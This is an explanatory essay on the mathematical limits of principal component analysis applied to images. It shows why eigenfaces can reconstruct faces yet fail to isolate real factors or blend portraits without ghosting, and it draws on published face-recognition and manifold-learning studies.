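Spread points evenly around a circle of radius one. The point at angle t has the coordinates (cos t, sin t), so one number, the angle, describes it completely. Both coordinates average zero over the whole circle. The average of cos² t is 1/2, the average of sin² t is also 1/2, and the average of cos t · sin t is zero. The covariance matrix is therefore

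C = [1/2, 0; 0, 1/2]

Both eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 1/2, so PCA needs two components, each with 50% of the variance, even though the data vary in only one way. Every direction is an eigenvector of this matrix, so the choice of two perpendicular directions is arbitrary.

The squares of the weights on the two components always add up to one, so either weight determines the other apart from its sign. The components therefore may not reflect two separate causes, even though they are equal in size and their weights are uncorrelated.

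If we keep only the horizontal component, we lose that sign. Angles of 60° and 300° both get a weight of 0.5. The top and bottom of the circle are as far apart as two points on it can be, but both get a weight of zero, so PCA reconstructs both as the centre of the circle, where there are no data. No other single component would have a smaller squared error, so the problem is using a straight line to describe a circle.

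Dadkhahi and Duarte (2016) argue in *Masking Strategies for Image Manifolds* that PCA arbitrarily distorts the distances between individual pairs of points, and so can change the local geometry of a curved manifold. PCA distorts the circle in this way when it keeps one component. With two components it preserves every distance, but only because it keeps the whole plane.

Blending two points on the circle also gives a point off the circle. The midpoint of two points an angle θ apart is cos(θ/2) from the centre, so it lies 1 − cos(θ/2) inside the circle. For points 10° apart the gap is 0.004, which hardly matters. At 90° it is 0.29, and at 180° the midpoint is the centre.

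PCA does much better if the data cover only part of the circle. For points spread evenly along a 60° arc, the first component accounts for 98% of the variance, and its weight rises steadily from one end of the arc to the other, so it is a good substitute for the angle. The second component measures how far the arc bends from a straight line, so it still does not stand for a second cause. But most people would ignore it because it accounts for only 2% of the variance.

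### One bright pixel on a ring

A flat subspace can fit a set of images much worse than it fits a circle. Suppose each image consists of 100 pixels arranged in a ring, where one pixel has a brightness of 1 and the others have a brightness of 0. There are n = 100 such images, and again only one thing varies, the position of the bright pixel.

Each pixel is bright in one image out of n, so its average brightness is 1/n. No two pixels are ever bright together. Write I for the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and 1 for the column of n ones. The covariance matrix is

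C = I/n − 11ᵀ/n²

Its diagonal entries are 0.0099 and all its other entries are −0.0001. To find the components, take any direction u whose entries add up to zero. Then 1ᵀu = 0, the second term vanishes, and

Cu = u/n

So every such direction is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1/n. These directions form a 99-dimensional space. The remaining direction, in which all pixels get brighter together, has eigenvalue zero because every image has the same total brightness.

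PCA therefore finds 99 components with equal eigenvalues. Any ten of them account for about 10% of the variance, and it takes 90 to pass 90%. An analyst who counted components to estimate the number of factors would get 99, when the correct answer is one. If we instead recorded the bright pixel's position as a point on a circle, PCA would need only two components, so the number of components depends partly on how we record the data.

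The pixel-by-pixel distance between two images also doesn't measure how far the bright pixel has moved. Any move changes one pixel from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the distance is √2 whether the bright pixel moves one place or fifty.

Suppose two images each have one bright pixel, at position 10 in the first and position 20 in the second. Their average has a half-bright pixel at each of those positions. It is at a distance of 0.71 from each original, but 1.22 from the image with its bright pixel at position 15. By this measure, the average is a worse approximation to the halfway image than to either original.

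Donoho and Grimes (2005), in *Image manifolds which are isometric to Euclidean space*, describe a gentler version of the same effect. They shift a smooth, round pattern across an image, scaled so that the squares of its brightness values add up to one. The distance between the original and shifted images grows until the two copies of the pattern barely overlap, then levels off near √2. For a bell-shaped Gaussian bump, the distance is 0.67 after a shift of one standard deviation, 1.12 after two, and 1.40 after four.

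### Why the components are waves

Single bright pixels are an extreme case, but part of the result holds for any pattern. If we draw a pattern on a ring of n pixels and shift it one pixel at a time all the way around, we get n images. Across these images, every two pixels d places apart take the same pairs of values, so their covariance depends only on d, and we can call it c(d). Each row of the covariance matrix is therefore the row above it shifted one place around the ring. A matrix with this property is called circulant.

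Now take a cosine wave with f crests around the ring, uₖ = cos(2πfk/n), and multiply it by C. Entry k of the result adds up c(d) · cos(2πf(k + d)/n) over all distances d. Because c(d) = c(−d), we can pair the pixel d places ahead with the pixel d places behind and use the identity

cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos a cos b

The result is

(Cu)ₖ = [Σ c(d) cos(2πfd/n)] uₖ

The expression in brackets is the same for every pixel, so the wave is an eigenvector and the expression is its eigenvalue. The sine wave with f crests has the same eigenvalue. Sine and cosine waves are therefore principal components for any pattern, whether a nose or a barcode. The pattern does affect the eigenvalues, and so the order of the components.

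For example, suppose the pattern is a Gaussian bump with a standard deviation of five pixels on the ring of 100. The two waves with one crest account for 39% of the variance, the two with two crests for 29%, and the two with three crests for 18%. The first ten components together account for 98%, which is excellent by the usual standards. Every image contains only one bump, but an analyst who saw this result might report that the images are mixtures of a few waves. Analysts of time series can find false waves in much the same way.

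The components together still determine the bump's position, although no single one does. As the bump moves, the weights on the one-crest sine and cosine trace a circle, and the angle around that circle gives the bump's position. To read off the position, we have to know to pair these two components and compute the angle.

For two-dimensional pictures, the corresponding change is rotation in the picture plane. If a picture is redrawn in polar coordinates, with one column for each angle, rotating it shifts the columns cyclically. *Optimal Approximation of Uniformly Rotated Images* (Uenohara and Kanade, 1998) uses this to calculate the best linear approximation from the waves of the discrete cosine transform, a standard tool in image compression.

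*Karhunen–Loéve Expansion of a Set of Rotated Templates* (Jogan, Žagar and Leonardis, 2003) illustrates the result with rotated pictures of a toy hammer. The table of dot products between the pictures is circulant, so its eigenvectors are waves that do not depend on what the pictures show. Each principal component is a sum of all the rotated hammers, weighted by one of these waves, so its brightness also rises and falls as a wave along any circle around the centre of the picture. The hammer's shape affects the height of that wave and where its crests fall, but not the number of crests.

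Jogan and colleagues extended the method to several pictures, each rotated through a full circle, and found that the components still consist of waves. They then applied it to a mobile robot with a panoramic camera. The robot recorded views at 62 places indoors, and the researchers shifted each view to 50 orientations. From these they built a model that the robot could use to find its position. The components suit this task because it doesn't require anyone to interpret them.

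These proofs assume a full circle of evenly spaced shifts or rotations. When a head turns from left to right, the far cheek disappears and the near ear comes into view, so the image doesn't simply shift around a ring. Portraits also differ in several ways at once. The proofs for rings therefore do not establish what eigenfaces must look like, but they show that a component can look orderly and account for much of the variance without resembling anything in the pictures.

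### One peak or two

Averaging two misaligned images produces a double exposure, or ghosting, but only if the images differ by enough. For two equal Gaussian bumps we can find the exact limit. Let each bump have a standard deviation of s, and place them at −a and a, so that they are d = 2a apart. Their average is

m(x) = ½ exp(−(x + a)²/2s²) + ½ exp(−(x − a)²/2s²)

A peak can occur only where the slope is zero. Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

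x = a · tanh(ax/s²)

The midpoint x = 0 always satisfies this equation. The right-hand side has slope a²/s² at zero and gets flatter on either side, so it can meet the straight line x again only if a²/s² is greater than one. If a is at most s, the midpoint is the only solution, and the average has one peak. If a is greater than s, there are two more solutions, one on each side, and the average has a peak at each of them and a dip at the midpoint. So the average of two equal bumps has a single peak only if they are at most two standard deviations apart.

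Suppose an eye were a smooth dark patch with a standard deviation of five pixels. If the left eye is eight pixels further to the right in one portrait than in another, the average of the two portraits shows one left eye, but if the difference is 14 pixels, it shows two. Even the single eye is paler and wider than one drawn halfway between the two positions, with only 73% of the original contrast and a standard deviation of 6.4 pixels instead of five.

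Blurring helps because it widens the bumps without moving them. A Gaussian blur with standard deviation b changes s to √(s² + b²). For the eyes that are 14 pixels apart, the new width has to be at least 7 pixels, so a blur of about 4.9 pixels is enough to merge the bumps. Blurring also removes detail finer than the blur, such as eyelashes and the outline of the iris.

Shrinking both portraits helps only to the extent that it removes fine detail, because the eyes and the gap between them shrink at the same rate.

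### Images with sharp edges

A real iris has a fairly sharp outline, and sharp edges cause a more serious problem for PCA than ghosting. Any smooth curve looks straight from close enough, as the 60° arc nearly did, so a flat subspace should fit photographs well if they lie on a smooth curve and differ only slightly from one another. The straight line that touches a curve at a point is called its tangent, and the equivalent for a manifold of more dimensions is a tangent plane. Donoho and Grimes showed that sets of images with moving edges have no tangents, so a flat subspace may fit them poorly even when the images differ only slightly.

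Their example is a black disk on a white background, but the arithmetic is easier for a square. If a black square ten units wide shifts right by a small distance r, a strip of width r on the left turns from black to white and an equal strip on the right turns from white to black, so the total area that changes is 20r. The distance between the two images is the square root of the sum of squared differences, which is √(20r).

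Halving a small step along a smooth curve halves the distance, but halving a small shift of the square still leaves 71% of it. If we shift the square by one unit in 100 equal steps, the distances add up to about 45. In 10,000 steps, they add up to about 447. The total keeps growing as the steps shrink, so the path has no finite length, although its two ends are only 4.5 apart.

We can also see this from the directions of the steps. Each step changes two thin strips, and the next step changes two different strips. The two changes share no pixels, so their dot product is zero and they are perpendicular. The path turns through a right angle at every step, and smaller steps only add more turns, so it never looks straight, however closely we examine it. Donoho and Grimes state as a theorem that shifting any image with edges produces a manifold that is continuous but not differentiable, with paths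 of infinite length.

*The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds* (Wakin, Donoho and colleagues, 2005) applies PCA to images of a disk whose centre stays within a small distance of a fixed point. It computes the first two components, since the disk can move in two directions, then halves the distance and repeats the calculation. If the manifold had a tangent plane, the planes spanned by the components should approach it and become nearly the same. Instead, the planes at distances of 1/4 and 1/8 are about 30° apart. The components look like rings around the edge of the disk, and the rings get thinner and stronger as the distance shrinks.

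Blurring restores the tangent planes, but different amounts of blur give different planes. Wakin and colleagues proved that for the moving disk, halving the blur turns the tangent plane by an angle that approaches 26.6° as the blur gets very small. Each further halving turns it by about the same angle, so the plane never converges. In a digital image the turning has to stop at the size of a pixel, but the researchers say it continues down to that scale.

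Hidden surfaces cause another problem, which blurring does not remove. Wakin and colleagues simulated photographs of a cube. When it faces the camera, only the front is visible. Tipping it forwards reveals one side face and tipping it backwards reveals the opposite one, so the picture changes differently in the two directions. The team sampled small random rotations around this view, blurred the pictures and ran PCA. Five components captured most of the variation, although a cube can rotate in only three independent ways. From a general viewpoint, with three faces visible, three components are enough. The number of components needed can therefore depend on the viewpoint. A turning head also hides and reveals its own parts, though less suddenly than a cube because it has no flat faces.

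Flat approximations can still be useful. Wakin and colleagues used them to find the position of a disk in an image of 256 by 256 pixels. They started with a heavy blur, used the tangent plane at that blur to improve a rough guess, and repeated the step with less blur each time. After four steps the error was far below the width of a pixel, and it was still below that width when they added heavy noise. But they had built into the algorithm the fact that the disk moves horizontally and vertically, and it computed its directions from those two movements. PCA has to find directions from the images alone.

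A nonlinear method can recover more from images alone. Donoho and Grimes tested Isomap, which measures the distance between two images by the shortest route through a chain of similar images. They gave it 100 small pictures of a disk at random positions, and it recovered the layout of the disk's centres almost perfectly, except where there were few pictures. In theory, the same should work for a cartoon face with moving eyebrows, eyelids and lips, though it may fail if objects hide one another. Even when the method succeeds, the layout can come out rotated, so that one axis mixes horizontal and vertical movement. Donoho and Grimes had to rotate and rescale their result before comparing it with the true positions.

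### Components with nearly equal eigenvalues

PCA can fail to give interpretable components even if the data are not curved. For example, two samples of photographs from the same source may give different eigenfaces. Szwagier and Pennec (2023) call this problem the curse of isotropy, in a paper titled *The curse of isotropy*. If two eigenvalues of the population covariance matrix are equal, the variance is the same in every direction of the plane that the two components span, so any perpendicular pair of directions in that plane is as good as any other.

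In a real sample, chance variation almost always makes the two eigenvalues unequal. Software therefore returns two definite components without warning that they are arbitrary. Szwagier and Pennec drew 25 samples from a round, two-dimensional bell-curve distribution, and the components pointed in all directions. More data would not have helped, because a round distribution varies equally in every direction.

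To decide when two sample eigenvalues are too close to tell apart, they compare two statistical models of the data. One gives each component its own eigenvalue. The other makes two neighbouring eigenvalues equal, which saves two parameters, namely one eigenvalue and one angle of rotation. The second model always fits a little worse. They choose between the models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each parameter that grows with the number of samples n. After some algebra, their rule is to treat eigenvalues ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ as equal if

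(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)/2 < n^(1/n) · √(ℓ₁ℓ₂)

The left-hand side is the ordinary average of the two eigenvalues. The square root on the right is their geometric mean, which is close to the average only if the eigenvalues are close to each other. For 1,000 samples, n^(1/n) is 1.0069, so under the rule, two eigenvalues count as equal if the smaller is less than 21% below the larger, regardless of the number of pixels. For example, eigenvalues of 1 and 0.8 count as equal.

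The 21% depends on the choice of criterion, and BIC tends to select simple models. Climate researchers have long used a rule of thumb by North and colleagues, under which two eigenvalues count as tied if their error bars overlap. At 1,000 samples, the limit under this rule is 8.6% with the usual error bars of one standard error, and 16% with error bars twice as long. The Akaike information criterion, which penalizes parameters less than BIC does, gives 12%. Szwagier and Pennec applied BIC to a range of standard data sets and found some ties between neighbouring eigenvalues in all but one. The ties affected large eigenvalues, which people usually interpret, as well as small ones, which they usually discard as noise.

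Face studies have often used far fewer than 1,000 images. For the 16 photographs in Turk and Pentland's typical training set, the BIC formula gives a limit of 70%, so an eigenvalue would have to be less than a third of the one before it to count as different. This figure is only a rough guide, because BIC is an approximation for large samples and the formula assumes normally distributed data. But it would be hard to justify interpreting the fourth and fifth eigenfaces of such a set separately unless their eigenvalues were very different.

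Szwagier and Pennec suggest interpreting the whole subspace that the tied components span. They either generate many images from it and see what the images have in common, or rotate the components within it until they become simpler by some measure. In a test with a known answer, they made 500 images by mixing nine wave-like patterns and adding noise. PCA returned mixtures of some patterns, especially in the fifth to eighth components. Rotating the components within the tied subspaces brought them closer to the original patterns.

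Szwagier and Pennec also tried this on eigenfaces, using 31 images of one person, each 60 by 64 pixels, from a collection in which pose and expression vary. They treated the second, third and fourth components as tied, and the next five as another tied group. This model had a better BIC than one with nine separate eigenvalues. The second, third and fourth eigenfaces looked blurry, but rotating them produced three images that they describe as "much more interpretable".

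This is weaker evidence than the test with known patterns because the researchers had no record of the true factors and judged the images by eye. They took the group sizes of one, three and five from a theory about how lighting changes the shading of a face. They also used a rotation designed to produce simple images, so it is not surprising that the results looked simpler. The example does show that blurry eigenfaces can be mixtures of clearer pictures that fit the data equally well under the model, so the fit gives no reason to prefer the eigenfaces as the explanation.

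Rotating the components solves the problem of tied eigenvalues but not that of curvature. For the bump on a ring, the sine and cosine with one crest have equal eigenvalues, so it is right to treat them as a single two-dimensional subspace. But every rotation of that pair gives another pair of waves, and none gives a component whose weight is the position of the bump, because the position is an angle and a component's weight is a distance along a straight line.

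### Good reconstruction from false components

A flat subspace can contain a curved set if it has enough dimensions. A plane contains the circle, and a subspace of 99 dimensions contains all 100 images of the bright pixel. A small reconstruction error therefore shows only that the images lie close to the subspace, not that they fill it or that its axes correspond to anything that varies independently. The ten waves capture 98% of the moving bump's variance, but they can also be added up to make countless images with no bump.

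Eigenfaces may therefore work well for compressing a set of face photographs, even if none of the components stands for a real factor. Finding out what varies between the faces requires different evidence, such as a match between a component's weight and a measured quantity like the angle of the head. The 60° arc shows that such a match is possible when the data cover a short enough piece of a curve.

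The curvature of a set of portraits depends largely on how far the features move relative to their size. If an eye is a smooth patch with a standard deviation of five pixels and its position varies by three pixels, the images lie close to a flat subspace and their averages show one eye. If its position varies by 20 pixels, the averages show two eyes. The proofs establish the limit, but we need photographs to determine which side of it a given set of faces falls on.

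## Experiments with blended faces and eigenface recognition

When two portraits have their eyes in different places, the average of their pixels can show four eyes. Averaging the portraits' eigenface weights instead and rebuilding a face from the result gives the same kind of picture.

### Why blending weights gives a pixel average

Suppose face A has the weights a₁, …, aᵣ and face B has the weights b₁, …, bᵣ. Their reconstructions are

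x̂_A = x̄ + Σ aₖuₖ

x̂_B = x̄ + Σ bₖuₖ

To go a fraction t of the way from A to B, we use the weights (1 − t)aₖ + tbₖ. The rebuilt picture is

x̄ + Σ [(1 − t)aₖ + tbₖ]uₖ = (1 − t)x̂_A + t x̂_B

The two sides are equal because (1 − t)x̄ + tx̄ = x̄. With t = ½, the result is the pixel average of the two reconstructions. Rebuilding a face from its weights is an affine map (a linear function plus a constant), so it takes straight lines to straight lines.

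Eigenfaces cannot remove the ghosting from a blend of two faces. If A and B are training photographs and we keep every component, the reconstructions equal the photographs, so the blend has the same ghosting as the average of the photographs. If we keep only a few components, the ghosting may be fainter, but only because both faces have lost detail.

A three-pixel version of the images with one bright pixel shows where the blend goes wrong. The bright spot is at the left (1, 0, 0), in the middle (0, 1, 0) or at the right (0, 0, 1). The two components again have equal eigenvalues, so we can choose u₁ = (1, 0, −1)/√2 and u₂ = (1, −2, 1)/√6. The left spot then has the weights (0.71, 0.41) and the right spot (−0.71, 0.41). Averaging these weights gives (0, 0.41), which produces the picture (0.5, 0, 0.5), with two half-bright spots. The correct halfway image is the middle spot, which has the weights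 (0, −0.82). The two components can represent this image exactly, but it is not on the straight line between the other two.

In this formula, raising the first weight by a given amount adds the same multiple of the picture u₁ to every face. Moving an eye to the left requires changing the pixels where that eye is and where it should go, and those pixels differ from one portrait to the next. So no single eigenface can move the eyes by a chosen distance in every portrait.

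### Lips 33 milliseconds apart

Averaging two images can produce ghosting even when they are consecutive frames of a film. In *Nonlinear Image Interpolation using Manifold Learning*, Bregler and Omohundro describe their work on a system that combined lip-reading with speech recognition. Their camera took 30 pictures a second, but the sound analysis produced 100 sets of measurements a second, so they wanted to fill in pictures of the mouth between frames. When they averaged two lip images taken 33 milliseconds apart, the result had two lower lips.

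They wanted a single lower lip, halfway between its two positions. To get it, they learned the curved surface on which the mouth images lie and stayed on it. They sorted the training images into clusters and ran PCA separately within each, which gave one small flat patch per cluster. They then joined the patches smoothly. To find the realistic image closest to a given picture, the program projects the picture onto every patch and averages the projections, giving nearby patches the most weight.

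The simplest way to use this surface is to average two images and then move the average to the nearest point on the surface. This fails if the two images are far apart. For example, the average of two opposite points on a circle is the centre, where every patch gets the same weight, so averaging the projections gives the centre again. Bregler and Omohundro therefore preferred a "manifold-walk". The program starts at one image, takes a small step towards the other, projects the result back onto the surface, and repeats this until it reaches the other image. It then adds up the lengths of the steps and returns the image halfway along the path.

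They first tested their approach on 256 artificial images of 16 by 16 pixels, each showing a bar at a different angle, and fitted 16 patches to them. The average of two such images shows both bars at reduced contrast, but the correct result is one bar at an angle in between. Because they had drawn the bars themselves, they could measure the error of each interpolated image. They compared the pixel errors of linear and nonlinear interpolation for different angles between the bars and concluded that the nonlinear approach works well.

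For real lips, they used 1,931 images of one person speaking, again at 16 by 16 pixels. In their example, the image from the manifold-walk looks much more like a real mouth than the average does. They also filmed a second person at 100 frames a second and used 2,560 images of 45 by 72 pixels. The average of an open mouth and a closed one showed both the upper and lower teeth, at reduced contrast. The nonlinear method produced half-closed lips with only the upper teeth visible, which was closer to what the mouth really does.

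The lip results are single examples that the researchers judged by eye, and they measured error only for the bars. This is weak evidence for how much better the nonlinear method is in general, but one average with two lower lips is enough to show that averaging can fail. Bregler and Omohundro also say that their method works when images vary in only a few ways, and that in more complex cases it can only be one part of a larger system. A whole portrait varies in more ways than a mouth does.

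Bregler and Omohundro still used linear methods. Earlier lip-reading experiments had shown that a flat ten-dimensional subspace could represent all possible lip shapes accurately, so for the larger images they first reduced the 3,240 pixels to 16 numbers with a linear projection, then looked for the curved surface inside that 16-dimensional subspace. The flat subspace contained good pictures of the mouth in every position, but a straight line between two of them passed through pictures with two lower lips. The three-pixel images have the same problem on a smaller scale.

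### Misalignments of five pixels

Ghosting can also spoil the reconstruction of a single face. In *Manifold Pursuit*, Shashua, Levin and Avidan took five aligned photographs of faces and shifted them out of alignment by at most five pixels. They computed principal components from the shifted photographs and used them to reconstruct one of the faces in its original position. The result was a ghosted image, even though the training set contained the same face shifted by a few pixels.

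This is not surprising with so few photographs, because every reconstruction is a weighted sum of the five shifted pictures, and no weighted sum of them puts all the edges of the face back in their original places. A larger training set would give PCA more pictures to combine, so we can't tell from this example how bad the ghosting would be with hundreds of faces. But Shashua and colleagues also found ghosting in a more practical test, in which they kept the stored photographs aligned and shifted only the new one, by up to about 15 pixels. Identification with PCA got worse rapidly as the shift increased.

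They also worked out how many extra dimensions a linear model needs in order to cope with small shifts. If I(x, y) is the brightness of a photograph, then after a small shift by a and b it is approximately

I(x + a, y + b) ≈ I + a · ∂I/∂x + b · ∂I/∂y

The two derivatives are also pictures, brightest or darkest along the edges of the face. If we add them to the model for each photograph, it can represent small shifts in any direction, but it needs up to three times as many dimensions. To represent rotation, stretching and shearing as well, it needs up to seven times the original number. The approximation fails for larger shifts because the shifted images no longer lie in a flat subspace.

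### Reconstructing faces from 40 numbers

Eigenfaces can reconstruct photographs of faces well if the photographs are carefully controlled. Sirovich and Kirby (1987), in *Low-dimensional procedure for the characterization of human faces*, used photographs of 115 men, mostly students at Brown University. They lined up each face by eye, using a vertical line through its middle and a horizontal line through the pupils, and adjusted the camera to make all the faces equally wide. They also rescaled the brightness of each picture to match two patches of cheek below the eyes. For most of their calculations, they cropped the pictures to the eyes and nose. About 40 weights were then enough to reconstruct a face to within 3%. Turk and Pentland later gave this error as about 2%.

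The subspace also worked for people outside the training set. Sirovich and Kirby tested it on three, again with 40 components. The errors for two women were 3.9% and 2.4%, although all the training faces were male. The error was 7.8% for the third person, whom they photographed under deliberately poor lighting.

In *Application of the Karhunen-Loève Procedure for the Characterization of Human Faces* (1990), Kirby and Sirovich used 100 of these faces to compute the components and set ten aside for testing. This time they kept an oval that included the mouth. They also added a mirror image of every face, which makes each component either exactly symmetrical or exactly antisymmetrical. With 50 components, the average error on the ten test faces was 3.68%, compared with 3.86% without the mirror images.

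These percentages are low partly because Kirby and Sirovich divide the size of the error by the size of the whole picture, which includes everything the face has in common with the average face. The reconstruction starts from the average face, so it gets that part right without any components. The variance gives a stricter figure. The first 50 components accounted for 95% of it, which leaves 5%. Variance is a squared quantity, so for the training faces the typical remaining error is √0.05, or about 22%, of a face's typical difference from the average.

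The 22% figure is more relevant to how much of an individual face the weights capture, although both ways of measuring are legitimate and the reconstructions looked good to the researchers. Kirby and Sirovich also worked under favourable conditions. They chose a uniform group of white men without beards or glasses, and cropped out most of the hair because including it made the reconstructions much less accurate.

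### Recognition under changes in lighting, tilt and size

A system can identify a person without reconstructing the face accurately. Turk and Pentland photographed 16 people in every combination of three lighting conditions, three head sizes and three sideways head tilts. They stored each photograph at six resolutions, for a total of more than 2,500 images. For each test, they computed seven eigenfaces from one image of each person, all taken under the same conditions. The system then assigned every image in the collection to one of the 16 people.

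Using only seven numbers for each face, the system was right on average 96% of the time when the lighting varied, 85% when the tilt varied and 64% when the size varied. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

Turk and Pentland explain the difference between lighting and size by looking at individual pixels. If only the lighting changes, each feature stays in place and neighbouring pixels remain highly correlated. Enlarging the head moves every feature away from the centre. A 20% enlargement moves an eye that is 20 pixels from the centre by 4 pixels, and a chin that is 50 pixels away by 10. Pixels that showed the chin now show the lower lip or the cheek, and most of the correlation between the images disappears.

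Tilting the head also moves the features, and a 10° tilt moves a chin 50 pixels from the centre by about 9 pixels. But the outline of a head is roughly round, so a tilt leaves much of it in place, whereas a change in size moves the whole outline and covers or uncovers background. This probably explains part of the gap between 85% and 64%. The gap also depends on how much Turk and Pentland varied the size and the tilt, so the percentages are not a general ranking.

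The training method made changes in size especially harmful. All 16 training images had the same head size, so they differed mainly in who was pictured. When the system receives an image of a larger head, part of the change falls outside the subspace, and the rest alters the seven weights. No separate weight represents size, so the system matches the altered weights to a different person.

Turk and Pentland could avoid these mistakes by letting the system reject a face as "unknown". When they set the threshold so that every identification was correct, the system rejected 19% of the images under changes in lighting, 39% under changes in tilt and 60% under changes in size. These rates might be acceptable when a camera films someone for a minute and the system can make many attempts, but less so when there is only a single photograph.

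### Components that track lighting

Blending photographs can give realistic results when the lighting changes, but not when the face moves. Suppose we photograph a motionless face once with a lamp on the left and once with a lamp on the right. If pixel values are proportional to the light that reaches the camera, the average of the two photographs is exactly what the camera would record with both lamps on at half strength, including both sets of shadows.

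For a matte surface without shadows, there is an even stronger result. Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997), in *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces*, write the brightness at a point p as

E(p) = a(p) n(p)ᵀs

where a(p) is the fraction of light that the surface reflects, n(p) is the direction in which it faces, and s combines the direction and strength of the light. The face determines a and n, so only s varies, and it consists of three numbers. All photographs of one motionless face therefore lie in a flat subspace of three dimensions. Real faces are shiny in places and cast shadows, so this is only approximately true for them.

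Flatness does not help to identify people if the changes in lighting are large. Two photographs of one person under different lamps can differ more than photographs of two people under the same lamp, so the leading components may mostly reflect the lighting. Suppose we describe each photograph by two numbers, the first depending on the lamp and the second on the person. Anna's two photographs are (−10, 1) and (10, 1), and Ben's are (−10, −1) and (10, −1). The variance is 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second. If we keep only the first principal component, we lose the number that depends on the person, and Anna's photograph under each lamp becomes indistinguishable from Ben's under the same lamp.

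Belhumeur and colleagues used a method that Ronald Fisher had devised in 1936 for classifying specimens. It requires labels that say who is in each training photograph. For a direction w, it compares the scatter between people, S_B, with the scatter among photographs of the same person, S_W, and looks for directions that make the ratio

wᵀS_B w / wᵀS_W w

as large as possible. For Anna and Ben, this gives the second direction. The researchers called the resulting pictures Fisherfaces. To make the calculation possible with few photographs and many pixels, they still used PCA first, but discarded only its smallest components.

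They tested the methods on two collections. The Harvard collection had 330 photographs of five people who held their heads still while the lamp moved. The Yale collection had 160 photographs of 16 people, with and without glasses, with the lamp in three positions, and with five facial expressions. For the Harvard results below, they trained each method on photographs with the lamp within 15° of the camera's direction. For the Yale collection, they identified each photograph by comparing it with all the others. The numbers are the percentages of photographs identified wrongly.

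| Method | Harvard, lamp at 30° | Harvard, lamp at 45° | Yale, cropped | Yale, whole face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenfaces | 4.4 | 41.5 | 24.4 | 19.4 |
| Eigenfaces without the first three | 4.4 | 27.7 | 15.3 | 10.8 |
| Direct comparison of pixels | 0.0 | 33.9 | 23.9 | 20.0 |
| One lighting subspace per person | 4.4 | 9.2 | 21.6 | 15.6 |
| Fisherfaces | 0.0 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 0.6 |

The eigenface results use ten components for the Harvard photographs and 30 for the Yale ones. When Belhumeur and colleagues dropped the first three components, they used the next ten for Harvard and the next 30 for Yale.

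With the lamp at 45°, ordinary eigenfaces misidentified 27 of 65 photographs. Dropping the three components with the greatest variance reduced this to 18, so the components that describe the photographs best were making recognition worse. The remaining errors suggest that lighting affects later components as well. Belhumeur and colleagues think it unlikely that the first few components reflect only lighting, and warn that dropping them may also discard information about identity.

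Fisherfaces made three errors on the same 65 photographs, using only four numbers per face. They are also linear, so the improvement over eigenfaces came from using the labels.

Comparing pixels directly, without PCA, was about as accurate as using eigenfaces on the Yale photographs and more accurate on the Harvard ones. In these experiments, eigenfaces mainly reduced the computation needed to compare images and did not isolate what distinguishes one person from another.

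The method with one subspace per person applies the three-dimensional result directly, storing a flat subspace for each person and choosing the one nearest to the new photograph. It did well when only the lamp moved, but it was wrong 21.6% of the time on the cropped Yale photographs, where people also smiled and winked. The researchers explain that photographs of a face no longer stay in a three-dimensional subspace when its expression changes.

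The researchers also tried to detect glasses, using 36 photographs, half of them with glasses. With ten principal components the error rate was 52.6%, no better than chance. A single Fisherface, computed from the labels "glasses" and "no glasses", had an error rate of 5.3%. The researchers thought this Fisherface worked like a template for glasses, and cited its appearance as support. PCA gives the same eigenfaces whether we want to find glasses or identify people, because it does not use the labels. The Fisherface is easier to name because the researchers specified in advance what it should detect. But it is still a set of classifier weights, and Haufe and colleagues warned that such weights could be large merely because they cancel noise.

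These collections were small, and Belhumeur and colleagues made no claims about larger ones. They also expected that all the whole-face results would have been worse if backgrounds or hairstyles had varied. But leading components also reflected incidental differences in other face data. In the uniform group that Kirby and Sirovich studied, the first component had its largest values on the forehead, because the men had different amounts of hair there. The third was antisymmetrical, "very probably" because of uneven background lighting. They inferred this from the pictures and did not measure it. Shakhnarovich and Moghaddam (2004), in *Face Recognition in Subspaces*, conclude that if lighting and expression vary a lot, two photographs with similar weights need not show the same person.

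### What a failed blend proves

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. For example, a disk is convex but a circle is not. If the set of realistic mouth images were convex, the average of any two of them would also be realistic. The average with two lower lips therefore proves that the set is not convex, even if most other averages look fine.

Lighting is different because, as Belhumeur and colleagues note, the images of a fixed object under all possible lighting conditions form a convex set. For faces, *Human Face Recognition and the Face Image Sets Topology* reports that shifts, small rotations and changes in lighting produce fairly simple sets of images, for which linear matching is reliable. Large rotations and changes in size make the sets "highly non-convex", which fits Turk and Pentland's poor results when head size varied.

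A failed blend also shows that principal components are not independent controls. Imagine one slider for each component, each with a range of permitted values. If the sliders were independent, any combination of permitted values would produce a realistic face. Setting every slider halfway between its values for two faces keeps it within its range and produces the pixel average of the two reconstructions. If both reconstructions are realistic but their average has two lower lips, the permitted range of at least one slider must depend on the positions of the others.

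PCA does not guarantee that its weights are statistically independent. Moghaddam, in *Principal Manifolds and Probabilistic Subspaces for Visual Recognition*, lists uncorrelated weights as one of PCA's main properties and points out that independence is the goal of another method, independent component analysis. That method can find different directions, but it is also linear. It still reconstructs an image as a weighted sum of fixed pictures, so weights halfway between those of two faces still give a pixel average of the two.

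Eigenfaces can still work for compression, even though a face halfway between two others might have four eyes. A compression program stores the weights of existing photographs and reconstructs only those photographs, so it never has to produce a blended face.

A system can identify people correctly if photographs of the same person are closer together than photographs of different people, even if blending the photographs produces ghostly images. This condition failed in the Harvard test because differences in lighting, not blending, moved photographs of the same person too far apart.

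A successful blend does not show that any single eigenface corresponds to a smile, a lamp or the width of a nose. Averaging two well-aligned portraits can produce a convincing face, and averaging two photographs of one motionless face under different lighting always produces an image that a camera could have taken.

### The purpose of eigenfaces

Eigenfaces were meant for a limited range of photographs. Turk (2013), in *Over Twenty Years of Eigenfaces*, recalled that the project began with a request from Arbitron, a company that wanted to measure television audiences with a device on top of the set. The device had to recognise family members and friends in the living room and ignore the dog on the couch. Most viewers would face the screen and sit still, few would try to deceive the device, and one identification every two seconds would be enough. The original paper likewise says that the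 method works well in "a constrained environment" but is not an elegant solution to face recognition in general. That eigenfaces cannot blend two portraits is therefore not a fair reason to call them a failure.

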